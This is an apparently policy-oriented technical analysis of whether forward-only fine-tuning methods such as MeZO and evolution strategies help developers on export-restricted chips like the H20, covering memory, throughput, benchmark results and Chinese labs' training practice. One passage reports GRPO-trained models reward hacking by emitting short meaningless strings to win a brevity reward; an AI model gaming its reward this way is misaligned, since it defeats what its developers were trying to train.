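Forward-only fine-tuning is even less necessary on the chips that became eligible for case-by-case review in January 2026. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, barely enough for the 1,120 GB that full training requires before counting intermediate results, and would process a billion tokens in 1.5 days. AMD's MI325X has 256 GB of memory and performs 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. Eight of them would have more than enough memory and would process the same billion tokens in 1.2 days.

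### Reinforcement learning, where the H20 is strong

Reinforcement learning depends more on memory bandwidth because the model must first generate its rollouts. With 16-bit weights, the number of operations per byte equals the number of sequences the chip generates at once, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit at 37 sequences on an H20 and at 295 on an H100. Liu gets the same 37 for 8-bit weights, because the chip reads half as many bytes but does arithmetic twice as fast.

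These crossovers leave out the key-value cache. The table gives the most tokens per second that eight chips could generate at their full rated speeds, first without the cache and then with 4,000 tokens of context per sequence. The second pair of columns also includes the arithmetic for attention.

| Sequences at once | H20, no cache | H100, no cache | H20, 4,000 tokens each | H100, 4,000 tokens each |
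|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 190 | 230 | 190 |
| 37 | 8,500 | 7,100 | 6,200 | 5,200 |
| 128 | 8,500 | 24,500 | 7,900 | 11,000 |
| 295 | 8,500 | 56,500 | 7,900 | 14,800 |

The H20 is slightly faster in batches of 37 sequences or fewer. The H100 is faster in large batches, but the cache reduces its advantage at 295 sequences from 6.7 times to 1.9 times. Once the average context passes about 15,000 tokens, memory bandwidth limits both chips at any batch size, and the H20 remains faster. Long chains of reasoning can reach that length.

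Memory capacity can also limit the batch before arithmetic does. For a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights on 16 H20s, Liu calculates that arithmetic would become the limit at roughly 225 sequences of 8,000 tokens. With one common way of dividing the model among the chips, memory is full at about 70 sequences. Developers also have a reason to keep batches small. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) notes that a larger batch gives each rollout a smaller share of memory bandwidth, so each one takes longer to finish.

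Measurements broadly support this picture of the H20. Yan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights to solve mathematical problems, and compared the cost per token on H20s and H800s. The H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient at generating rollouts, and the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient at training. An H800 cost 2.85 times as much to rent, so each H20 generated rollouts at about 95% of an H800's speed but trained at only about a ninth of it. Bandwidth alone would predict slightly faster rollouts on the H20, and the chips' rated arithmetic speeds imply much faster training. The team found that even five H20s trained more slowly than one H800, although on paper they should have matched it.

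A forward-only method could help an H20 owner most here, because evolution strategies (ES) generate rollouts but skip the backward pass. If eight H20s generate a billion tokens in batches of 37, with 4,000 tokens of context, at 80% of the speed in the table, generation takes 2.3 days. Training on those tokens takes another 10.3 days with full backpropagation, or 6.9 with LoRA. In the same total time, ES could generate 5.4 times as many tokens as full backpropagation, or four times as many as LoRA. On eight H100s, ES could generate only 1.6 times as many as full backpropagation.

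The H20's margin is lower in Yan and colleagues' cost figures. Training on a token cost 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as generating it on an H20, which gives a break-even of 3.3 to 3.5. On an H800, the ratio was about 0.3 and the break-even is about 1.3. They did not test ES, but their measurements agree with the calculation that avoiding the backward pass is worth much more on an H20.

ES can lose some of this margin if every altered model has its own full set of weights and so needs its own batch. Even a population of 30, with 37 sequences each, requires 1,110 rollouts per update. EGGROLL's shared weights avoid most of this problem.

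A company that also has some training chips can get much of the benefit without ES by generating rollouts on H20s and updating the weights on the training chips. For the same budget, Yan and colleagues' mixed clusters trained 2.3 to 2.8 times as fast as H20s alone. Copying updated weights to the H20s over a 1.5 GB per second link took 13.5% of the training time. ES would send only seeds and scores instead of weights, but a company with both kinds of chips has little need to give up backpropagation.

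### Chips with little memory, slow links or no backward pass

The memory saving matters more on a chip with 24 GB of memory, typical of a good consumer graphics card. The 70-billion-weight model would need 47 such chips for full training with Adam, seven for LoRA and six for a forward-only method. At 4 bits, two chips are enough for either LoRA or forward-only fine-tuning. A single chip could fully train a model of at most 1.5 billion weights with Adam. With forward passes alone, it could fine-tune a model of nearly 12 billion weights at 16 bits, or nearly 48 billion at 4 bits. LoRA can fine-tune models almost as large. Forward-only methods are needed for models that nearly fill the chip and leave LoRA no room for intermediate results.

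Slow links between chips also give forward-only methods less of an advantage over backpropagation than the size of a full gradient suggests. At 1 GB per second, the limit in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example of a sealed group of chips, sending a LoRA gradient takes only about 0.6 seconds. Chips that share one copy of the model can divide it by layers, so that each passes on only 16 kilobytes per token. At the same speed, this takes 1.6 seconds for 100,000 tokens, and backpropagation sends the same amount again in the other direction. Forward-only methods have a clear advantage only when separate copies of the model are linked by something like an ordinary internet connection, where sending even LoRA's half a gigabyte takes 45 seconds per step.

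The answer is less certain for chips built only for inference. Some keep the model in SRAM, very fast memory on the chip. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) puts the bandwidth of such chips, including Groq's LPU, at hundreds of terabytes per second but their memory capacity at tens of gigabytes. At 40 GB per chip, holding the 70-billion-weight model would take four chips, and full training with Adam would take 28. With less memory per chip, both numbers would rise proportionally.

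Whether such a processor could run backpropagation depends partly on its software. The backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, like the forward pass, so a chip that does one has most of the circuitry for the other. But the manufacturer's tools may accept only finished models, and the chip may have no room to store intermediate results. In that case, the owner could change the model on that chip only by forward-only fine-tuning, and would still need a way to load altered weights or small added matrices. A two-point method would also require the chip to return the model's token probabilities, whereas ES could score the text the model writes.

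No method can change weights that are fixed in a chip's circuits. If the chip accepted extra numbers in front of the user's text, an engineer could still train those numbers with forward passes. *FZOO* tested this approach, called prefix tuning, on a language model with about 350 million weights. Prefix tuning changes the model's behavior, but it is a much smaller change than rewriting the weights.

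Even an owner of these processors needs forward-only fine-tuning only if they have no access to an ordinary GPU. Two H20s can run LoRA on ten million tokens in about 6.6 hours, for roughly $24 at the rental price above. The owner could then load the altered model onto the inference processors.

### Utilisation, software and the number of steps

The 40% utilisation assumption could be too low or too high. IFP used a range of 40–90% when estimating how long Tencent would have needed to train a model on H20s. At 90%, the ten-day run takes 4.6 days. High utilisation is plausible because slow arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data. In Liu's tests on an H20 cluster, matrix multiplications reached 89% of peak 8-bit speed, and memory reached 81% of its rated bandwidth. But a full training run also has communication and other delays, and Yan and colleagues' results suggest that H20s lose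 a lot of speed when many of them train together.

Chips can also fall far short of their rated speed on small batches. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured a 7-billion-weight model writing one sequence at a time. The model used 27% of the available memory bandwidth on an H100 but 79% on the much slower L4, partly because the H100 spent more of its time waiting for the host computer to launch work. The H20's bandwidth is closer to the H100's than to the L4's, so its advantage with a single sequence may be smaller than its specifications suggest.

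Software overhead can also cancel the saving per step. Two forward passes should take a third less time than a forward and a backward pass, but *FZOO* reports that a MeZO step on a model with 1.3 billion weights took 0.72 seconds and an Adam step took 0.58. The operation count leaves out the time spent changing the weights and restoring them. Infer-ZO, which leaves the original weights unchanged, shows that better software can remove most of this overhead.

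The number of steps affects the run time more than any of these factors. Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would make the run 2.5 times as fast, whereas needing 30 times as many tokens would stretch the forward-only run from one week to almost seven months. That multiple varies with the task, the model and the method, and can't be read from a chip's specifications.

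## Experiments with forward-only fine-tuning

Early experiments with forward-only fine-tuning used tasks with very short answers. Researchers have since tested forward-only methods on arithmetic puzzles and competition mathematics, where the methods have done better but the comparisons are harder to judge.

### Classification and reading tasks

Researchers usually test zeroth-order methods on older language benchmarks that require at most a few words of output. In SST-2, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in RTE it determines whether one sentence follows from another. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in SQuAD and DROP it gives short answers based on a passage.

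MeZO set the standard in 2023. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needed up to 12 times less memory than fine-tuning with backpropagation, but it learned slowly. *FZOO* reports that MeZO needed about 20 times as many forward passes as Adam on RoBERTa-large, an older model with 350 million weights, counting each Adam step as four passes. A MeZO step takes two passes, so MeZO needed about 40 times as many steps, which is worse than the 30-fold multiple in the longest example of the previous section.

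FZOO tests eight random directions per step and takes larger steps where the loss varies little. On RoBERTa-large it needed 18 times fewer forward passes than MeZO, which brought it close to Adam, but the average reduction across all the models was only threefold. For models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, FZOO needed 8 to 10 times fewer steps than MeZO, but each step took nine forward passes instead of two, so the number of passes only about halved. If Adam is also 20 times faster than MeZO on these models, FZOO would still need roughly 9 to 11 times as much computation as Adam. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, each FZOO step also took longer, at 1.66 seconds compared with 0.58 for Adam.

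The largest model tested was OPT-66B, which has 66 billion weights. FZOO averaged 71.5% on four tasks, and MeZO averaged 69.8%. FZOO scored almost nine points higher than MeZO on RTE but five points lower on another task. The tests included no Adam result for a model of this size.

Two methods from 2026 improve on FZOO. GRZO gives each text in the batch its own random direction while still using two forward passes per step. ZO-Act, by Dong and colleagues, searches a small space based on the patterns in each layer's inputs. The table gives average scores on the six tasks that both papers used, calculated from their published results.

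| Method | Llama 3 8B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, all weights | 88.3 | 85.0 |
| LoRA | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| ZO-Act | 85.7 | 76.8 |
| GRZO | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| FZOO | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| MeZO | 76.2 | 72.5 |

ZO-Act has a higher average score than LoRA on Llama 3 8B, but almost all of its lead comes from CB, a small test of whether a writer is committed to a statement. On CB, the model tuned with ZO-Act got 50 of 56 answers right (89.3%), and the one tuned with LoRA got 41 (73.2%). On the other five tasks, ZO-Act averages 85.0, LoRA 84.5 and Adam 87.5. On OPT-13B, ZO-Act trails LoRA by more than two points and Adam by about eight.

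Not all of the scores come from new runs. Dong and colleagues took most of their baselines from an earlier paper, and the Adam and LoRA scores are identical in both papers, which suggests a common source. Tan and colleagues trained every method for 20,000 steps of 16 texts, but an FZOO step needs several times as many forward passes as a GRZO step, so GRZO did about as well as FZOO, or better, with less computation.

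Dong and colleagues did compare methods at nearly equal numbers of forward passes in a second test, on eight sets of common-sense questions. ZO-Act used 180,000 passes to fine-tune Llama 3 8B and averaged 70.8%. Most of the other forward-only methods used 200,000 and scored between 57.6% and 68.2%. The untuned model averaged 21.2%, but much of the improvement probably came from learning how to present an answer. On one set with two choices per question, where guessing would score about 50%, the untuned model scored zero and the tuned one scored 58.4%. The test had no backpropagation baseline. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ZO-Act still takes longer to run than ordinary fine-tuning and is often less accurate.

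The memory figures are much more favourable. On A100s, an older generation of Nvidia data-centre chip, GRZO fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with peak memory use of 17.82 GB, only 0.08 GB more than a forward pass alone. Each step took 0.97 seconds, so 20,000 steps would take about five and a half hours. MeZO took 0.79 seconds per step but barely reduced its training loss on two of the tasks that Tan and colleagues plotted. However, GRZO's training diverged with four texts per batch and was unstable with eight.

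### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Reasoning tasks suit evolution strategies (ES) better, because reinforcement learning, like ES, has to generate answers before it can learn from them. In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 17 from 49, 41 and 73 by calculating 49 − (73 − 41).

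The researchers trained seven models on 200 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. ES used a population of 30 altered models for 500 iterations, or three million answers if every altered model answered all 200 problems in each iteration. The reinforcement-learning methods were PPO, an older standard algorithm; GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem; and Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. All three use backpropagation and had the same number of scored answers as ES.

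| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement-learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES outperformed reinforcement learning on every model. Both methods generated the same number of answers, which if anything favored reinforcement learning, because it must also run a backward pass. By the rule of thumb used earlier, ES needed about a quarter as much arithmetic.

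The baselines are a weaker point. Qiu and colleagues say they searched for good settings for each reinforcement-learning run, but the search they published covers only PPO and one implementation of GRPO. Dr.GRPO, the strongest baseline on five of the seven models, seems to have run mostly on a software library's default settings. Such details matter a great deal. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, one implementation of GRPO reached 14.8% and another 27.8%. That difference is twice ES's lead over Dr.GRPO, so better tuning might have erased that lead.

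On mathematics, Qiu and colleagues found ES only competitive with reinforcement learning. They used ES to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on a standard set of problems, then compared it with three published models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. One of those teams had used different training data. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they chose which versions of the ES model to present by their benchmark scores. They say this is standard in the field, but it tends to inflate the reported scores.

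Two more tests had no reinforcement-learning baseline. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model went from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, with a population of 50 over 1,500 iterations. A 3-billion-weight model went from about 2% to between 66% and 70% on four-by-four Sudoku; the paper gives two slightly different final scores. In the Sudoku run, 32 altered models each answered 800 puzzles in each of 2,500 iterations, or 64 million answers in total. ES can clearly teach a model something it could barely do before, but the Sudoku run used a lot of inference for a very small puzzle.

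### Comparing the methods by the clock

Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same hardware and time instead of the same number of answers. EGGROLL, their version of ES, ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batched inference. With large populations it was over a hundred times as fast as standard ES.

On Countdown, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35% on a single GPU, while GRPO reached 23% in the same time. EGGROLL also did better than GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. In both tests, EGGROLL had far more answers to learn from because it could generate more in parallel. On the single GPU, it generated 1,024 at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. If each update used one such batch, EGGROLL learned from about 630,000 answers on Countdown and GRPO from about 59,000. On GSM8K, the ratio was about 24 to 1.

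ES may not need 11 or 24 times as many answers as reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues got better results than reinforcement learning from the same number, though with different models and settings. But with ratios this large, EGGROLL's lead depends on how many answers fit into memory. Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV-7, a recurrent model that summarises earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. A transformer, the design behind Qwen, Llama and most other language models, has a key-value cache that grows with the text, which leaves less room for parallel answers. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models, EGGROLL performed only about as well as GRPO, so the evidence favours rough parity for transformers.

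The researchers' largest fine-tuned model had 14 billion weights and was trained for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its score rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition. On HMMT, another competition, it rose only from 11% to 13%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gains there amount to about five and eight more problems solved. In a related experiment, the researchers also used the 2024 edition to pick the best version of a 7-billion-weight model, so that edition is a poor test of the smaller model.

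Sarkar and colleagues did not run a GRPO baseline for the 14-billion-weight model because they considered GRPO infeasible with the extra memory that Adam requires. This is probably a limit of their set-up rather than of GRPO. At 16 bytes per weight, the model and the data structures needed to train it take up 224 GB, or 7 GB per GPU if split evenly across 32 GPUs. Splitting them requires more complicated software and more communication between chips. ES avoids both, which is an advantage, but not one that a well-equipped developer needs.

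### Rewards and population size

Small populations can fail for the reasons given in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling*, so 30 is not a safe choice for every task.

Reward design can reduce the risk that nearly all altered models get the same reward. Some of the models in the Countdown test solved fewer than 1% of problems before training, so a reward only for right answers would often have been zero for every altered model. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave a tenth of that reward for putting the answer in the requested format, so models that got every problem wrong could still get different rewards. They rewarded only right answers in the mathematics test, but that model could already solve many of the problems.

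Sarkar and colleagues adjusted the scoring instead. They compared each altered model's score on a question with the rest of the population's scores on it, then averaged over all the questions. They divided by a single measure of spread for the whole batch, so that a question on which nearly all the models scored the same did not get too much weight. Anyone using ES on a new task has to make choices like these, and a bad one could multiply the number of forward passes needed or prevent learning.

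### The dispute over forgetting

Other researchers reported in 2026 that ES fine-tuning makes a model lose abilities it had before. The method's developers dispute this.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence comes from training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give shorter answers. They used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed, to measure how far each tuned model's output probabilities had moved from the original's. One ES setting reached a reward of 0.919 out of 1 with a divergence of 0.81, and a gentler one reached 0.889 with 0.27. The best GRPO setting that did not cheat reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO sometimes cheated by giving short strings of meaningless symbols. ES did not do this, even though it had no such penalty. Its results also varied much less between runs.

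On this task, ES changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward. But the researchers trained on two prompts and tested on eight, all simple, such as naming the capital of France. They treat low divergence as a sign that the model has kept its abilities, but eight easy prompts are not enough to show whether it can still write a program or translate a contract.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some forgetting. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku runs, the weights moved mostly in directions that did not affect the Sudoku score. That movement could still have damaged other abilities, which the score does not measure. The weight changes after Countdown training are consistent with this, because for most models Qiu and colleagues could hardly distinguish them from a random walk.

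How much forgetting matters depends on the goal. A company that wants a model for one narrow task may not care if it gets worse at others. A developer who trains a general-purpose model in several rounds would need to test its other abilities after each round.

### Training from random weights

Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a tiny language model without backpropagation. It had six layers, each outputting 256 numbers, and predicted text one character at a time. All its weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which ordinary backpropagation handles badly. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, reached 3.58.

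EGGROLL needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline to reach that result, and the baseline was itself fairly weak because it used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. A population of two, which corresponds to MeZO, did much worse than larger populations. The experiment confirms that pretraining with forward passes is possible, but it takes far more compute than a developer short of computing power would have.

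### Small GPUs and quantised models

*ZO2* (2025) keeps the model in the host computer and sends it to the GPU one block at a time, so a GPU with 18 GB of memory can fine-tune a model with 175 billion weights. Li and Ding explain that *ZO2* moves the next block while the GPU is still running both forward passes on the current one. *DistZO2* extends the approach to several GPUs.

This makes training slower, because all the weights, which take up 350 GB at 16 bits, have to reach the GPU at every step. Over a connection that carries 64 GB per second in each direction, like the H200's, this takes at least 5.5 seconds per step, or about 30 hours for 20,000 steps. That is slow but feasible on a single GPU. The memory figure also does not show how well a model this large learns from two forward passes per step.

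Quantised models need less memory. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B in 5.8 GB, which would fit on many laptops with a graphics chip. It averaged 82.0 on the six tasks in the table above, compared with 85.7 for the 16-bit version and 76.2 for MeZO at 16 bits. On the common-sense questions, quantisation lowered the score by about five points.

Tan and colleagues combined GRZO with an earlier 8-bit method, QuZO, and raised QuZO's score on DROP from 52.3 to 63.9, almost as high as GRZO's score at 16 bits. They only simulated the 8-bit arithmetic, so their experiment does not measure how much time or memory it would save.

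Sarkar and colleagues used a simple method to round the weights of a 7-billion-weight RWKV model to 8 bits, after which it could not solve any GSM8K problems. They then used EGGROLL to train the rounded model to match the original's predictions, and it could again solve some of the problems. The training restored a lost ability rather than adding a new one, but it shows that forward-only fine-tuning can usefully change a model whose weights are all whole numbers.

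### Fine-tuning on a system built for serving

Much of the time forward-only methods take in published comparisons is due to their software. Li and Ding found public code for 22 methods that came after MeZO, and 18 of them derive from MeZO's code, which rewrites the whole model several times per step. On Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, one such step moved 1,093 GB of weight data and took 911 milliseconds.

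Li and Ding then removed the unnecessary work piece by piece. Storing the random changes and updates as thin matrices cut the time to 304 milliseconds, and sending the evaluations to a serving program cut it to 205. Packing texts of different lengths together, without blank padding, cut it to 98. Backpropagation could also benefit from better packing, so the fall from 911 to 205 milliseconds, a factor of 4.4, is the fairest estimate of how much the old code slowed forward-only methods. Earlier comparisons of running time, including FZOO's, may have made these methods look several times slower than they need to be, but comparisons of the number of forward passes do not have this problem.

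In a separate measurement, a complete Infer-ZO training step on Qwen3-14B took 92.99 milliseconds, 1.16% more than the 91.93 milliseconds for the same inference without training. Across 15 models with up to 32 billion weights, the overhead ranged from 1.6% to 10.2%, and it stayed near 5% or below for models with at least 6.7 billion. At 93 milliseconds per step, 20,000 steps would take about half an hour. This test used short film reviews in batches of 16, and longer texts would take correspondingly more time.

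Li and Ding also ran training on a copy of Qwen3-8B while sending it 10 to 30 customer requests per second. The system handled about 99% as many customer requests as it did with a similar background load that involved no training. In the batches they checked, customers got exactly the same outputs as they would have without the training requests. Training still uses capacity; the 99% figure compares it with other background work, not with an otherwise idle system.

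These timings come from larger models than the learning results. Li and Ding mainly used a model with 1.3 billion weights to check that Infer-ZO learns as well as LoZO, an existing method. After 20,000 steps on film reviews, Infer-ZO reached 91.4% accuracy and LoZO reached 91.1%. They also report that their system can train on Countdown, a task where the model has to generate its answers. So Infer-ZO makes each forward-only step much faster, but it does not reduce the number of steps.

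### Model size, run length and chips

The evidence thins out quickly as models get larger, especially for reasoning.

| Kind of experiment | Largest model | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 66 billion weights (*FZOO*) | 100,000 steps of two passes, for methods that Dong and colleagues compared with ZO-Act |
| Reasoning | 14 billion weights (Qiu and colleagues; Sarkar and colleagues) | 2,500 iterations, or 64 million answers, on a 3-billion-weight model (Qiu and colleagues) |
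| Speed or memory only | 175 billion weights (*ZO2*) | Not a test of learning |

DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model is almost 50 times as large as the largest model in the reasoning tests. Nothing in the results so far suggests that ES gets worse with size. Its lead over reinforcement learning on Countdown was generally wider for the larger models, up to 8 billion weights. But each run trained on only one kind of narrow problem. Developers who post-train a frontier model want it to improve at many things at once, over much longer answers, without losing what it can already do. Even with a model of that size, a result on Countdown would be weak evidence that ES can achieve this.

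The chip also affects which method looks best. Tan and colleagues timed GRZO on A100s, where it took 23% longer per step than MeZO. GRZO does an extra matrix multiplication in every layer but spends less time rewriting weights. The H20 has about half the arithmetic speed of an 80 GB A100 and about twice the memory bandwidth, so the extra multiplication would take longer and the reduced rewriting would save less time. GRZO would therefore probably lag further behind MeZO on the H20.

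Li and Ding used an unmodified style of serving request, but they ran it on GPUs, which can also do backpropagation, so they did not test processors built only for inference. They describe an earlier system, MobiZO, that fine-tunes through ExecuTorch, software for running finished models on phones and similar devices. The two systems make it plausible that inference software is enough for fine-tuning, if the processor can load the changes to the model.

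## How models are fine-tuned in practice on restricted or weaker chips

Several laboratories have reported fine-tuning models with ordinary backpropagation on H20s, H800s and Chinese accelerators. If backpropagation had been impractical on the chips that Chinese companies could get, their engineers would have had a strong reason to adopt forward-only methods.

### Fine-tuning on H20s

*DeepTrans* (2025) describes a small job: training a model to reason at length before it translates. The researchers started with supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, which took about one GPU-hour in total, or seven to eight minutes on eight H20s. They then ran reinforcement learning on 16 H20s, using eight to train the model and eight to run a quantised DeepSeek-V3 that scored its translations. This stage took 2,000 GPU-hours, a little over five days, and would cost about $3,700 at the earlier rate of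 $1.85 per GPU-hour. Evolution strategies (ES) would have needed the same scoring model, so skipping the backward pass could have saved work on only half of the chips.

Yan and colleagues' chip comparison also included a set-up of 88 H20s with no stronger chips. This set-up was slow, but it ran backpropagation.

The largest claimed case is Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, report that the model's README file states that Tencent trained it on H20s. Their own analysis of the training scripts narrows the hardware to a few modern data-centre GPUs but can't distinguish an H20 from an A100. The scripts use Nvidia's communication library, a 16-bit number format that older Nvidia chips lack, and a way of moving data directly between GPUs that Nvidia supports only on data-centre products.

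The scripts may not show how Tencent pretrained the model, either. A copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms describes the training framework as a way for outside developers to fine-tune the model. IFP's suspicion that Tencent trained a large model on H20s also relies on Tencent's own publications, so it isn't independent confirmation.

This uncertainty matters less for fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues found that the scripts use ZeRO stage 3, a technique that spreads the weights, gradients and optimiser state over many GPUs. The code was therefore written for backpropagation and meets its memory demands by using more chips.

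### Ant Group's mixture of chips

Ant Group pretrained a large model partly on weaker hardware, which is much harder than fine-tuning one. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by Ant's Ling Team, describes Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion weights, of which each token uses 28.8 billion. Ant trained it on nine trillion tokens using five kinds of chips, labeled A to E. Device E has the specifications of an H20 (147 trillion operations per second and 96 GB of memory), and Device D has those of an H100 or H800.

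Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on a lower-specification system, a saving of 20%. At the lower rate, training on all nine trillion tokens would cost about 46 million yuan, or roughly $6 million.

The H20-like chip, device E, probably did not produce this saving. At Ant's listed hourly prices, each unit of peak arithmetic costs 38% more on device E than on device D. Device A, which has 370 trillion operations per second and 64 GB of memory, costs 32% less per unit than device D. Device A was also the most widely available of the five, and device E was the least available. Ant's prices fit the earlier finding that the H20 is expensive per unit of arithmetic, though an H20 could still have been cheaper in practice if it ran much closer to its peak speed.

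Ant's engineers had difficulty moving a training run between different kinds of chips. Some operations that mixture-of-experts models need were missing or behaved differently on certain chips, and small rounding differences built up over a long run. The engineers worked with chip vendors on these software and numerical precision problems and kept using backpropagation.

### DeepSeek-R1 on H800s

R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a much larger case of fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. Both models have about 660 billion weights. DeepSeek used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create examples for supervised fine-tuning.

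The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $295,000 at $2.00 an hour, the H800 price given in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, or about $780,000 at the $5.28 that Yan and colleagues use. Neither figure includes pretraining the model DeepSeek started from, or the preliminary experiments DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-weight model with A100s.

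The H800 has nearly the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so R1 is not direct evidence about the H20. But Yan and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate for the same work on H20s. They found that H20s generated rollouts at about 95% of an H800's speed and trained at about a ninth of it. *DORA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement-learning systems, reports that generation takes 50–80% of each training step's time. If that range holds for R1 and R1-Zero, and training took the rest, H20s alone would need about 370,000 to 710,000 GPU-hours, or 2.6 to 5 times as many as H800s.

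A group of 2,048 H20s could finish this in one to two weeks and, by IFP's calculation, would stay within the supercomputer rule. At $1.85 per GPU-hour, it would cost $0.7 million to $1.3 million, compared with about $0.75 million for the same two runs on H800s at Yan and colleagues' price. The estimate could be too low, because their largest model had 14 billion weights and a 660-billion-weight model may run less efficiently across many H20s. Even if the true cost were several times higher, a large Chinese company could afford it.

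### Training on Chinese accelerators

Huawei has trained large models on its own Ascend processors. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion weights that Huawei pretrained on 13.2 trillion tokens and then post-trained, using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1.7 times as many as Llama 3 70B. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports training a larger, mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed.

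Huawei has an interest in showing that its chips can train models, and it designed these models to run on them. Using Ascend chips to change a model that someone else built is a better test of the modification version of the premise. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. The team updated all the weights on Ascend 910C chips to make the model better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. Huawei took part in the work, according to Tom's Hardware.

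At 16 bytes per weight, the data structures for training a model of this size take up 25.6 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. That is the combined memory of 267 H20s. The team also measured communication between chips at 52% of the processors' working time. The backward pass through DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, was among the slowest calculations.

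This is a more promising setting for forward-only fine-tuning than the H20. A manufacturer that wants its chip to run a new model has to write fast software for the forward pass anyway, while the backward pass takes extra work. But backpropagation already ran on the Ascend chips at about 12% of peak speed with the publicly available training recipe. The team raised this to 34% by improving the software, close to the 40% assumed in the earlier calculations for Nvidia chips.

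It is less clear how often Chinese developers train on domestic chips. The research group Epoch AI analysed 1,604 Chinese AI job postings, and its "best guess" is that Chinese laboratories use these chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. It lists post-training large models and training small ones as exceptions. One example is GLM-Image, an image-generation model with 16 billion weights that the Chinese company Zhipu says it trained entirely on domestic chips. If Epoch AI is right, domestic chips weaken the strong version of the premise less than they weaken the modification version.

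### Splitting reinforcement learning between chips

Developers can also use inference-oriented chips to train a model without running backpropagation on them. In split reinforcement learning, different chips do different parts of the work:

1. The generation chips hold a copy of the model and write rollouts.
2. A program or another model scores the rollouts.
3. The training chips run forward and backward passes on the scored rollouts and update the weights.
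4. The training chips send the new weights to the generation chips.

Only the third step involves backpropagation. The first is ordinary inference, and it usually takes most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) and *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) give measurements for particular tasks.

| Source | Task | Share of time spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
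| *History Rhymes* | Programming, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| *DORA* | Reinforcement learning in general | 50–80% |
| Gao and colleagues | Fixing software over many turns | 54% |

The shares vary because the tasks differ. In Gao and colleagues' test, the model worked inside simulated computers. Preparing them took 15% of the time, and training took 23%. What counts as generation also differs between systems, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

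When generating rollouts takes most of the time, inference-oriented chips can greatly increase how much reinforcement learning a fixed number of training chips can do. Suppose a company has 100 H800s, which spend 80% of their time generating rollouts and 20% training on them. If H20s do all the generation instead, the H800s can train full-time and process five times as many rollouts. At the relative speeds Yan and colleagues measured, about 420 H20s could generate enough rollouts to keep the H800s training full-time.

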